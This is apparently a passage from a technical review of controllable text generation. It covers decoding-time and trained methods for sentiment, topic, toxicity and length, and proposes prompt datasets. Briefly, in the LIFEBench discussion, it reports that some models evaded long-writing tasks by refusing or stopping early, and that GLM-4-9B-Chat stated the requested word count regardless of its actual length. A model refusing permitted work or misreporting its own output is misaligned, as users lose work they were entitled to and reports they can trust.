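Their own breakdown at 256 tokens suggests that fading attention to the prefix is a smaller part of Air-Decoding's problem than the theory implies. Boosting the prefix alone raised sentiment accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4% and topic accuracy from 87.0% to 87.4%, with hardly any change in perplexity. Most of the improvement, and nearly all of the increase in perplexity, came from boosting the prompt. The results fit the theory better with a plain prefix and no comparison between guides, where boosting the prefix raised sentiment accuracy from 68% to 77%.

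Topic control may weaken for a different reason. Yang and colleagues also ran FreeCtrl, which adjusts activations instead of using a prefix. Its sentiment accuracy rose with text length, from 95% to 98%, while its topic accuracy fell from 74% to 63%. The subject can change many times in a long text. A sports report can move to the club's finances and then to the city council without any sentence being out of place, and a stronger signal from the start of the text may not do much to prevent that.

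Detoxification showed no such general decline. Text generated by Llama-2-7b with PREADD had an average toxicity of 0.297 at 64 tokens and 0.280 at 512, and LaPA² lowered the 512-token figure only to 0.273. Boosting the prompt is a bad idea here because the test prompts are themselves toxic. When Yang and colleagues tried it with Air-Decoding, toxicity rose from 0.231 to 0.261.

### What labelled text adds

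Controlling an attribute does not always require a large labeled dataset. DExperts used about 1.5 million comments for toxicity, but Air-Decoding used only a few thousand examples per class. PPLM controls topic with a list of words, and GeDi could steer text toward some new topics without new data. A self-guided method such as PREADD needs only one well-chosen sentence.

Memory use and speed depend more on a method's design than on where its guidance comes from. DExperts keeps two extra models in memory. GeDi adds one model with 345 million parameters to a main model with 1.5 billion, and takes 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the main model alone. PPLM adds almost no parameters but takes 3.1 seconds per token because it computes gradients at every step. Air-Decoding stores a single model and runs it with different prefixes. The self-guided method of 2022 was not much faster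 than GeDi, slowing generation by about 40% compared with GeDi's 60%.

Labels seem to improve control for some attributes but not others. DExperts clearly beat the self-guided methods on toxicity, but PREADD, which uses no labels, beat FUDGE on sentiment.

The LaPA² experiments include a more direct test, apparently by accident. For sentiment, Yang and colleagues replaced Air-Decoding's trained prefixes with the plain words "Very positive:" and "Very negative:", which makes the method self-guided. They kept the same base model, opening prompts, classifier and control strength. Accuracy was 96.1% on 64-token texts, compared with the 96.8% Zhong and colleagues reported on 50-token texts using prefixes trained on 10,000 reviews. With the comparison between guides removed, the plain words did slightly better than the trained prefixes, at 67.5% against 62.2%. The text lengths differ a little and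 the figures come from separate papers, but the labelled reviews seem to have contributed little.

Labels may still save someone from finding the right wording. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 94% with "Very positive:", 86% with "Positive:" and 78% with "A positive text:". It would be difficult to tell which wording to use without a classifier or a set of labelled texts.

For topic, Yang and colleagues kept the trained prefixes, so the faster fading of topic control could partly reflect the type of prefix. Their method would have allowed them to try "Sports:" and "Business:" instead, which would have been the simplest way to find out whether topic control needs labelled text.

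## Experiments on controlling length

Length is the easiest to measure of the three attributes that Xu and colleagues named in 2022, because a program can count words without a classifier. It is also the hardest to control, because the model has to end the text at the target word count.

Several methods can make a text shorter or longer than usual. Keeping the length within a range, such as 8 to 12 words, is harder, and attempts to hit an exact count are seldom reliable unless the model has a running count to work from.

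### Asking for a length

The simplest approach is to state the length in the prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 tasks, each with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. They asked for exactly that length, at most that length or at least that length. For exact requests, they took the relative error $d$, the actual length minus the requested length divided by the requested length, and turned it into a score:

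$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & d<0\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & d\ge 0\end{cases}$$

A text that is 10% too short scores 61, while one that is 10% too long scores 82, on the theory that a user can delete the excess. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75 and missed the requested length by 13% on average. Nineteen models scored above 90 on "at most" requests, which a model can satisfy by writing very little, but only six did on "at least" requests.

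The models had the most trouble with long texts. No model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more, and at 8,192 words more than 10% of responses evaded the task, for example by refusing it or breaking off early. Zhang and colleagues also prompted the models to output the word count of their own texts. GLM-4-9B-Chat output the requested number even when its text had a different length.

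Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested thirteen models, the newest from spring 2026, on answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 82% of the time, GPT-5.5 63% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58%. The average for eleven models was 49.5%, though they missed by only 0.7 words on average. (The other two, both Gemini models, produced such short answers that the researchers suspected a technical fault and left them out.)

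Six of the models were also allowed a range of 8 to 12 words for a single sentence. They succeeded 89% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the same six models on exact counts.

These figures probably understate what the best models can do. GPT-5.5 had its reasoning switched off, and a model that can draft an answer and count the words before replying should do better on short texts. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft and count in its reasoning, though this did not help with long texts.

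Success also depends on how the request is worded. The wording "Use no word count except N" reduced the average success rate from 49% to 19%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 81% to 24%, although human annotators nearly always took it to mean an exact count. A steering method may therefore outperform a plain prompt only because the prompt was badly worded.

### Acting on the stop token

Decoding-time length control is older than GPT-2. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) compared it with length control learned during training, using a network that turned the first sentence of a news article into a headline. Without length control, the headlines averaged 38 bytes, which is 38 characters in plain English text.

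One of their methods, fixLen, gives the stop token a score of minus infinity so that the network cannot end the headline itself. When the headline passes the target length, the program replaces its last word with the stop token. The program uses beam search, which keeps several candidate headlines and ranks them by total probability. That total includes the probability of stopping, so headlines that can plausibly end at that point rank higher. The other decoding-time method, fixRng, lets the network stop at any point but discards candidates whose length is outside a permitted range.

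The two trained methods give the network the desired length as an input. LenEmb supplies at every step the number of bytes remaining. LenInit supplies the target length only at the start, so the network has to keep track of how much remains.

Kikuchi and colleagues tested all four on 500 documents, with a hard upper limit on length in every case. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a headline shares with headlines written by people.

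| Method | 30 bytes | 50 bytes | 75 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixLen (decoding) | 14.3 | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| fixRng (decoding) | 13.8 | 20.1 | 26.0 |
| LenEmb (trained) | 14.2 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| LenInit (trained) | 14.3 | 20.9 | 25.9 |

Trained control was slightly better for the longer headlines, but never by more than a point, and had no clear advantage at 30 bytes. Decoding-time control did well here, but headlines are an easy case because each is a single phrase that needs little planning, and beam search can compare complete versions before choosing one.

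LenInit also shows that a network can learn to control the length of its output. Given a target of 30 bytes and no hard limit, it produced nine candidates for a story about bird flu, all between 28 and 32 bytes long. The ordinary network's candidates ranged from 32 to 57 bytes.

Changing the probability of an ending without regard to the target length can badly degrade the text. *Efficient and Training-Free Control of Language Generation* (2022) describes gamma sampling, which can shorten GPT-2 Small's sentences by making sentence-ending punctuation more likely. At one strong setting, when sampling from the whole vocabulary, perplexity reached 6,844. Removing improbable tokens first reduced the damage, presumably because a full stop could then appear only where it was already likely under GPT-2.

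Training can also change how readily a model stops. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) multiplies the stop token's part of the training loss by a weight $W$. A larger $W$ penalizes the model more for running past the end of a reference summary, so its summaries become shorter, possibly with some loss of quality. The method is meant to cap length, so it does not let users set a target length for each text.

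### Steering activations towards brevity

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a vector for conciseness. They ran pairs of prompts through a model, one with an added instruction such as "The answer should be brief" and one without. The vector is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, scaled to length 1. They multiplied it by the control strength $c$ and added it to one layer's activations at every token.

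Phi-3 Mini, a small instruction-following model, wrote film plots of 324, 228, 203, 81 and 23 words at vector strengths of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The prompt did not mention length. A second vector, built from requests for long answers, made texts longer.

Stolfo and colleagues tested length limits on 200 prompts, asking for at most one, two, three, four or five sentences. Adding the conciseness vector at $c=20$ made the model comply significantly more often at every limit. They used the same vector each time, so the prompt set the limit and the vector only pushed the text towards it.

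They also built a separate vector for each exact number of sentences from one to five. These vectors significantly improved compliance in four of the five cases, again with the request also in the prompt. The experiment does not show whether the four-sentence vector could produce four sentences without the request.

A plot of the vectors suggests that the model may represent a general sense of "short" and "long" more clearly than particular numbers. The vectors for brief answers lie at one end of a rough line, and those for three or more sentences lie together at the other.

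Stolfo and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about each task and answer them for each text. Steering lowered the scores by an amount the researchers considered reasonable compared with the effect of a written instruction to answer briefly. Some loss is unavoidable with this test when texts get shorter, because many of the questions are about whether the text covers a particular point.

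The conciseness vector from an instruction-following Gemma 2 9B also shortened the text of the corresponding base model. This matters for models like GPT-2, which don't follow instructions, so such a vector is hard to get from them directly.

Researchers have since applied the idea to the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. *VERS* (2026) describes a method called Manifold Steering, which removes noise from a direction associated with reflection, when a model reviews its own work.

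*Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a vector built from pairs of verbose and terse prompts. It reports the median length of only the successful outputs and counts failures separately, because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures and failed outputs are often unusually long.

### Budgets for reasoning

Cutting off a model's reasoning is safer than cutting off an essay, because the model can still write a complete answer afterwards. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this to control the length of reasoning at decoding time, with a method called budget forcing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning.

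If the reasoning reaches the maximum number of tokens, the program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model goes on to its answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the program blocks that marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it re-read the question, counted again and got three.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared this with other ways of limiting the reasoning, using 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They ran each method at several limits.

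| Method | Runs within the token limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 5 of 5 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 2 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | 3 of 5 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think for a short or long time | 1 of 2 | 36.7% |
| Sampling again until the reasoning is short enough | 5 of 5 | 40.0% |

Budget forcing controls length perfectly by design, but prompts that stated a limit failed to do so. The model could not reliably count tokens, even after training on such prompts. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

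Sampling again until an output is short enough is the exact filtering that Bayes' rule describes, but keeping the reasoning under 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts. Scores also fell as the limit rose, probably because the longer attempts included more in which the model had made mistakes and gone back to fix them.

Adding "Wait" repeatedly raised the AIME score from 50% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The benefit levelled off by about the sixth time, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Blocking it twice without adding words left the AIME score unchanged and lowered scores on two other tests by 2.5 to 3 points. So preventing a model from stopping does not ensure that the extra text is useful. This probably also applies to essays and stories, which the experiment did not test.

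The method has had several successors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, a family of models that kept budget forcing but learned from better reasoning examples, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. *UniT* (2026) applies the idea to rounds of image editing. If the model stops too early, the program blocks the stop token and adds "Let's edit the image". If the model goes over budget, the program keeps the image from the last permitted round.

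Other budgets have had less predictable effects. In a comparison in *Plan and Budget* (2025), one overall budget reduced token use by about 27% for two open models on one set of problems. On another set, OpenAI's o4-mini used 8% more tokens with the budget than without it.

### A running count

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three models to estimate the number of tokens in each of their own summaries. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. In the two Qwen models, better estimates also tended to go with better length control.

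The remedy is to have the program track length for the model. At the end of each sentence, the program pauses generation, inserts a short note giving the length so far, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains the notes. This method works at decoding time by changing the text the model reads, and does not edit its weights or logits.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on summaries of government reports, with targets of 100 to 400 tokens, 100 to 400 words, or 5 to 30 sentences. The table gives the average error in each unit. The last column shows how another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the quality of the texts with a word target.

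| Model and method | Tokens | Words | Sentences | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, request only | 58 | 71 | 15.9 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, running count | 61 | 32 | 1.4 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, request only | 52 | 61 | 3.8 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, running count | 23 | 21 | 0.6 | 4.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, request only | 109 | 33 | 2.9 | 4.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, running count | 34 | 16 | 0.3 | 4.72 |

The count improved length control in every case except Qwen3-4B with a token target, and quality fell only slightly. Measured in words, the remaining errors are about one sentence long, which makes sense if the model gets the count only between sentences, where it either stops or writes another one. Updating the count more often could lower quality, since Markergen, an earlier method that inserts counts mid-sentence, lowered Llama's quality score to 3.54.

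The approach worked less reliably on general questions, where there may be nothing more to say. Qwen3-8B's token error stayed at about 60, and its quality score fell from 7.8 to 6.8. Adding a worked example to the prompt cut the error to 10 and restored the quality.

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that asks the model to keep count by writing countdown markers in the text. With targets from 1 to 1,000, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time, up from 1.9% with an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.6% to 72.1%. The task was to write coherent text on any subject, which is much easier than answering a question well in exactly 300 words. Still, the result suggests that models miss length targets largely because they lose count.

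### Training a model to keep to length

Most trained methods also give the model some kind of count. *Hansel* (2024) adds special tokens to the training texts at regular intervals, so the model learns how far it is from the target length. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) gives a small model a continuous signal of its progress through the text. An earlier method that encoded the position relative to the target length worked only for lengths similar to those in its training data.

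*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports a much smaller intervention, which teaches the model one new word. Researchers replaced "ensure" with this word in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words", and trained the word on pairs of responses, one that met the requirement and one that did not. A Gemma model never met the requirement when the request used "ensure", but met it much more often when the request used the new word.

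Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 of its own answers to general questions. The answers often missed the requested length, so they changed each request to fit its answer, give or take a few words. The average error in length fell from 60 to 24 tokens and from 46 to 28 words, and quality rose slightly, but the error in the number of sentences rose from 1.8 to 2.2. When they also trained the model with a running count, the errors fell to 16 tokens, 14 words and 0.4 sentences.

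*Ruler* (2024), which puts a special length token in front of the text, was trained on the same data. Its length error was 21 words, lower than ordinary fine-tuning's, but its quality score was only 6.7, compared with 8.1.

### Could a model guide its own length?

Decoding-time methods can make text shorter or longer. Stolfo and colleagues changed the length by changing the strength of vectors taken from the model's own activations.

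A method closer to the 2022 one would fine-tune a copy of the model on the model's own long outputs and use the copy during generation. None of the experiments above tested this, so what follows is inference.

The 2022 formula would need changes first. At $\alpha=0$ it favours tokens to which the copy gives a low probability, and a copy trained on long texts gives the stop token a low probability. If the shortlist has ten tokens, and the copy gives the stop token a probability of 0.01 and the other nine 0.11 each, then after inversion the text has a 55% chance of ending there. The copy would shorten texts, but only at points where the original model already had the stop token on its shortlist.

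*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives a more suitable way to combine a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Applied to a whole text $y$, it amounts to

$$P_\lambda(y)\propto P(y)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{copy}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

This is PREADD's formula with a fine-tuned copy in place of the prompted model and $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. According to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), running both models roughly doubles the time and memory needed.

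Suppose the original model's texts average 100 tokens and the copy's average 200, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, and the two models differ in nothing else. At $\lambda=0.5$, the formula gives an average of 150 tokens, so adjusting the strength controls the average length. But the standard deviation is still 30, so only 38% of texts come within 10% of the target.

If the copy were trained only on texts close to 200 tokens, so that its output lengths had a standard deviation of 10, it would hit 200 fairly well. But $\lambda=0.5$ would give an average of 190 instead of 150, so the copy would be of little use for setting other lengths. In practice a program applies the formula one token at a time, which only approximates these results.

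To handle any target length, the guide needs to know the target. Qwen3-8B became better at following a requested length after training on its own relabelled answers, with the request in the prompt. The texts didn't need labelling by hand because a program can measure their length. But the errors were still larger than with a running count, so a copy trained this way would probably track length only roughly.

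*Length Value Model* (2026) comes closest to the missing method. Its guide is trained on completions sampled for many prompts, and at each token it predicts how much text remains. It steers generation without changing the main model. If the completions come from the model it steers, the method is self-guided in the same sense as the 2022 method. Unlike a fixed bonus or penalty for stopping, the prediction changes with every token. Adding it to the number of tokens already written gives an estimate of the final length, so a program can adjust generation well before the end.

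## Prompt datasets for attributes other than toxicity

Self-detoxification uses prompts to produce training text for the toxic copy and to test the steered model. Prompts for producing training text only have to make the model show the attribute often. Testing also needs ordinary prompts, to check how steering affects everyday writing, and hard prompts that push the text in the opposite direction from the steering.

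Xu and colleagues thought that other attributes would need a new dataset like RealToxicityPrompts, but for sentiment a suitable one had existed since 2021.

### Building RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, started from OpenWebText, a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, dropped those shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so a random sample would have contained few. They therefore divided the 0-to-1 scale into four equal ranges and drew 25,000 sentences from each.

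They then cut every sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as the human continuation, and scored each half separately. After filtering, about 99,000 prompts remained, averaging 12 tokens. Although half of the sampled sentences scored above 0.5, only 21,744 of the prompts did, because the toxic words were usually in only one half of the sentence.

In these human sentences, a toxic first half did not predict a toxic second half. Language models, however, are more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic prompt. When GPT-2 Small wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, at least one was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the others. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a much larger model, also found that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompt. Self-detoxification depends on this tendency. It also depends on the half-sentence format, because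 GPT-2 can only continue a text.

The figure could be 88% even if most continuations were not toxic. If all toxic prompts were alike, a toxicity rate of 8% per continuation would be enough, since $1-0.92^{25}\approx 0.88$. Prompts differ, so the true average must be higher, but a randomly chosen toxic prompt still doesn't reliably produce toxic text. Because every prompt came with a score, Xu and colleagues could take the 5,000 highest-scoring prompts, whose continuations averaged nearly 0.5. That left more than 16,000 toxic prompts unused, so they could easily have tested their method on prompts that hadn't supplied its training text.

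### The dependence on Perspective API

Perspective API scored the sentences, sorted the prompts and graded the steered text. Hartmann and colleagues call this kind of arrangement circular, because a method that shares the scorer's mistakes gets good marks for them. (They count DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, but its guides learned from human labels. Liu and colleagues used Perspective only to grade the results and to build one baseline.)

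The sorting has not been stable either. Perspective's later version labelled only about half as many of the prompts toxic. Repeating the 2022 selection with that version would have left about 11,000 prompts to choose from, and the top 5,000 would probably have been somewhat different. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Xu and colleagues generated up to 200 tokens, which is perhaps 800 or 900 characters. If the limit applied to their measurements, the scores for their longest texts cover little more than the first half.

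Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February and does not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for later scorers. The scores that come with RealToxicityPrompts can still be used to sort its prompts, but neither set of scores can be used to grade continuations that models write in 2027.

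The replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, much as Perspective did. Guard models such as Llama Guard classify text according to a written policy, so the result depends on who writes it. Sentiment and topic are easier to measure consistently, because researchers already score them with open classifiers and can store the exact version they used.

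### The sentiment prompts of 2021

Liu and colleagues made their sentiment prompts from the same web text. They cut sentences in half, kept openings of 4 to 10 tokens and picked 100,000 at random. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier labelled each one positive or negative. The researchers kept 5,000 neutral prompts with 12 or 13 positive continuations, 2,500 negative prompts with none, and 2,500 positive prompts with 24 or 25.

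Gehman and colleagues had sorted prompts by their wording, but Liu and colleagues sorted them by the model's continuations. Sorting by continuation suits self-guidance better because a grim opening can still lead to a hopeful sentence, and only the continuation goes into the training text.

The 2,500 negative prompts could therefore have supplied the text to train a copy of GPT-2 to write negatively. Half of them, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens each, would yield 625,000 tokens, leaving the other half for testing. That is nearly six times the 109,000 tokens of negative film reviews that Liu and colleagues used to train their anti-expert. Less text might be enough, since DExperts still reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi when they trained its toxicity expert and anti-expert on only about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of non-toxic text, which took about three minutes.

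The set has some weaknesses. It is specific to GPT-2 Large, and another model might continue the same prompts with a different sentiment. Nobody balanced the topics, so the negative prompts may well contain more crime and war than the positive ones. The same classifier both sorted the prompts and scored the steered text.

Sorting prompts by 25 sampled continuations each also makes the prompts look more extreme than they are. A prompt whose continuations are positive 10% of the time has a 7% chance of producing 25 negative ones out of 25. Liu and colleagues report that unsteered GPT-2 wrote 0.00% positive continuations for the negative prompts. Fresh samples from 2,500 prompts would almost certainly have included a few positive ones, so the baseline probably reuses the continuations from the sorting step. Reusing them would make every steering method look slightly more effective than it was,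 but hardly enough to matter for the larger effects.

### Why 35 prompts are too few

The other well-known set comes from Dathathri and colleagues, who tested PPLM with short, general openings such as "The potato". Lorandi and Belz count 35 of these prompts. Of the twelve systems they compared, five had used the prompts in their original papers.

The 35 prompts were chosen to be neutral, so they can't draw out an attribute. One could generate thousands of continuations from them and train a copy of the model on the negative ones, but that copy would see only 35 different openings. The set is also too small to filter by sentiment. Liu and colleagues kept the most negative 2.5% of their 100,000 prompts, and the same cut would leave less than one of these 35.

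As a test, the set is too small to be precise. With $m$ prompts and $n$ continuations of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompts}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{mn}$$

where the first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from chance within each prompt. More continuations shrink only the second term. If the success rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 35 prompts leave a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way, however much text the model writes. With 5,000 prompts the margin is about 0.6 points. Comparing two methods on the same prompts narrows the gap somewhat, since an easy prompt is often easy for both.

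Small sets also miss rare failures. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation from every model they tested, including the detoxified ones. A random sample of 35 prompts from their dataset of 100,000 would contain none of these 89% of the time, while a random 5,000 would contain about 16. Few experiments run the full dataset, so a set that large is useful mainly as a pool from which to pick extreme and difficult prompts.

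### Topic labels, story openings and length requests

Researchers mostly take topic labels from AG News, a collection of news articles on world events, sport, business, and science and technology. The dataset contains labelled articles rather than prompts, but its sentences could be cut in half to make prompts, using Gehman and colleagues' method. Some systems use different topic categories. Lorandi and Belz had to match "sports" to "fitness" for one system, and two others had no category for sport, business or world news.

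Story collections such as WritingPrompts and ROCStories supply many neutral openings. ROCStories contains five-sentence stories that a model can finish. Lorandi and Belz added 1,571 items from a story-completion test and 625 captions. None of these prompts are sorted by how a model continues them.

| Set | Size | Draws out an attribute | Tests control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | about 99,000 prompts | toxicity | toxicity |
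| OpenWebText sentiment prompts | 10,000 sorted prompts from a pool of 100,000 | sentiment | sentiment |
| PPLM prompts | 35 prompts | no | rough checks only |
| AG News | about 120,000 training articles | topic, if cut into openings | supplies topic labels |
| WritingPrompts | 300,000 stories with prompts | no | neutral openings |
| ROCStories | 100,000 stories | no | neutral openings |
| LIFEBench | 10,800 length requests | length, in models that follow instructions | length |

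Length control is usually tested with a written request, as in LIFEBench. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) added ten limits on word or sentence count to existing prompt sets, and the results varied widely between sets. Asked to continue a text in exactly five words, the same Mistral model succeeded 34% of the time on news openings, 34% on stories, 20% on the sentiment prompts, 12% on RealToxicityPrompts and never on the PPLM prompts. Each figure comes from only 20 to 50 prompts, so some of the spread is chance, but testing on a single set would have been misleading.

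### Labels from a language model

Ashok and Póczos also wanted to study attributes for which no labelled text exists, such as "understandable by a 5-year-old". Their algorithm needs a set of prompts, the model to be steered, a second model that can follow instructions, and a plain-language description of the attribute. The model to be steered continues every prompt, and the second model then classifies each continuation by whether it fits the description.

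They took up to 10,000 prompts per task and generated three continuations of each. GPT-3.5, given two worked examples, answered "True" or "False" to a question such as "is the text exciting as opposed to boring?" They then trained a smaller classifier on the answers and used it to steer generation. They used 20 PPLM prompts, generated 50 continuations of each, and could not set any of these prompts aside for testing.

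The method trains its classifier on the kind of text it will score, whereas sentiment classifiers are often trained on film reviews and then applied to news or chat. It also lets a researcher adjust the definition of an attribute by rewriting a sentence.

The labels are its weak point. Ashok and Póczos say the method works provided the second model classifies "reasonably well", but their evidence for this is indirect. They paid people to rate the steered texts from 1 to 10. FUDGE, which used the labels, raised the rating for non-toxicity from 6.48 to 7.38 but for sensationalism only from 7.08 to 7.18. The gain in non-toxicity suggests that the toxicity labels were useful, while the small gain in sensationalism could mean poor labels, weak steering or a model that was already sensational enough. The definitions were also rather subjective. "When the police arrived, Carrie was sitting on the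 front lawn" was one of the two examples that taught GPT-3.5 what counts as exciting.

Checking a scorer directly against human judgments takes relatively little work. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts. A check on human writing can therefore overstate a scorer's accuracy on machine-generated text.

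The algorithm labels continuations of the prompts it is given. Grouping the labels by prompt gives the share of each prompt's continuations that show the attribute, and Liu and colleagues sorted their sentiment prompts by this share. Three continuations per prompt are too few, since they allow only four possible shares. With 25, labeling the continuations and then sorting the prompts would turn a written description of the attribute into a sorted prompt set.

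Language models can also write the prompts, as GPT-4o did for the concept vectors of Zhang and colleagues. They kept only the requests that had worked, which is worth copying because a model asked for gloomy text may not produce it. Stolfo and colleagues paired requests that shared a task, which is also worth copying because it keeps the subject constant. Base models need openings instead of requests, but a chat model could write those in pairs too. For example, "Fans left the stadium singing because" and "Fans left the stadium weeping because" differ in one word and share a topic and a length.

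### A proposal for sentiment

The specification proposed in the rest of this section combines procedures that worked separately. It would need a trial before anyone relied on it.

A sentiment dataset should start with a pool of at least 100,000 openings from web text, plus machine-written pairs like the one about the stadium. The model to be steered should write the continuations, since prompts that suit GPT-2 may not suit its successors. Generating 25 continuations for every prompt is wasteful, so the model should first write five. Prompts whose five continuations do not all share one sentiment are dropped, except for a random sample kept for the neutral set. A prompt that leads to negative text half the time has only a 3% chance of passing as negative, while one that does so 98% of the time has a 90% chance. The model then writes 25 new continuations for each remaining prompt, including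 those in the sample.

The positive set should contain prompts with at least 24 positive continuations, the negative set those with at least 24 negative ones, and the neutral set those with 12 or 13 of each. Liu and colleagues used 2,500 positive, 2,500 negative and 5,000 neutral prompts, which seems adequate. The reported unsteered rates should come from a new batch of continuations that was not used to select the prompts.

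Half of the text for each pole should go to training and half to testing. Sentences from the same source document should stay in the same half, and so should both members of a machine-written pair.

The test has to include prompts whose sentiment is the opposite of the one requested. The version of DExperts with only an anti-expert had some effect on neutral prompts, but on negative prompts it made only 4% of continuations positive, compared with 36% for the full method. Testing on neutral prompts alone would have hidden most of that failure. The test also has to cover both directions, because the full method made 64% of continuations negative on positive prompts, far above the 36% it made positive on negative ones.

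### Keeping the subject constant

If most of the negative prompts concern crime, a copy of the model trained on their continuations will learn to write about crime as well as to express negative sentiment. Steering away from the copy would then remove both. Drawing equal numbers of prompts from each combination of attributes, even the rare ones, avoids this problem, and Gehman and colleagues did the same for levels of toxicity.

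Two sentiments, four topics and three length bands make 24 groups, so 100 prompts in each would make a set of 2,400. The length bands should apply to the continuations as well as the prompts, since complaints may run longer than compliments. Some groups will be hard to fill. If only 2% of 2,500 cheerful prompts led to text about world news, that would leave 50 to divide among three length bands. A larger pool would help, as would machine-written prompts aimed at those groups, provided they pass the same filter.

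Balanced prompts can still produce unbalanced text. Before training a copy of the model, it would be sensible to compare the topics and lengths of the positive and negative continuations, and to discard texts from whichever group has too many.

### Changes for topic

Topic prompts can come from news articles, with each sentence cut in half. The article's label is only a first guess at the prompt's topic, because "The company said on Tuesday that" could open a story about almost anything. As with sentiment, prompts should be classified by their continuations. A prompt belongs to sport if at least 24 of its 25 continuations are about sport, and it is neutral if they cover several subjects and none dominates.

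When the requested topic is sport, the hard prompts are those that reliably lead to text on another topic. Four topics give twelve pairs of starting and requested topics, and 200 test prompts for each starting topic would cover all twelve, because each prompt can be used with three different requests. The sentiment of the prompts should be balanced within each topic, for the same reason that topics should be balanced within each sentiment.

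The scorer needs an extra category, "none of these", because a classifier with only four news topics has to assign a recipe to one of them. It should also be trained on data from a different source than the prompts. All three topic classifiers that Lorandi and Belz used were trained on AG News and were about 94% or 95% accurate on it. They may agree because they are right or because they make the same errors.

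### Changes for length

The procedure behind RealToxicityPrompts cuts continuations off, so it doesn't show how long they would have been, which a prompt dataset for length control needs to record. Gehman and colleagues stopped every continuation after 20 tokens, and Xu and colleagues stopped theirs after 200. A dataset for length control has to let the model finish, with a limit high enough that few texts reach it, and should record which ones do.

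For a base model, one can sort openings by the typical length of their continuations. Some openings should lead to short texts, some to long ones, and some to either. The hard test is to ask for a long text after an opening that normally leads to a short one. Openings may not predict length reliably enough for this, but the openings of whole documents, such as letters, recipes and news reports, will probably work better than sentence halves.

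For a model that follows instructions, the set should pair each neutral task with several length targets, so that only the length changes and the subject stays the same. The targets should include exact counts, ranges, and upper and lower limits, each worded in at least two ways, because Zhan and colleagues found that wording matters a lot. The same tasks can also produce long or short texts for training if they include a request for a long or short answer, which the program then removes from the training text.

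A program can count words, but it needs testing too. Ashok and Póczos also set limits on parts of speech. No method they tried ever produced exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, yet nearly all outputs were scored as having no pronouns. Texts of several sentences seldom avoid pronouns altogether. A counter that nearly always returned zero would produce this pattern, so the fault may lie in the checking. Counting a few dozen texts by hand would show whether it does. A second scorer should judge whether the text ends properly, since a program can meet a word limit by cutting a sentence short.

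### Two scorers for two jobs

Picking the prompts that a classifier scores as most extreme concentrates its mistakes. Suppose 1% of prompts always lead to negative text, and another 1% lead to dry, factual text that the classifier always mistakes for negative. The classifier is wrong about only one prompt in a hundred, but half of the "negative" set consists of its errors. If the same classifier also scores the steered text, nobody will notice these errors. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by having people compare the outputs, and the raters also preferred DExperts on the hard prompts.
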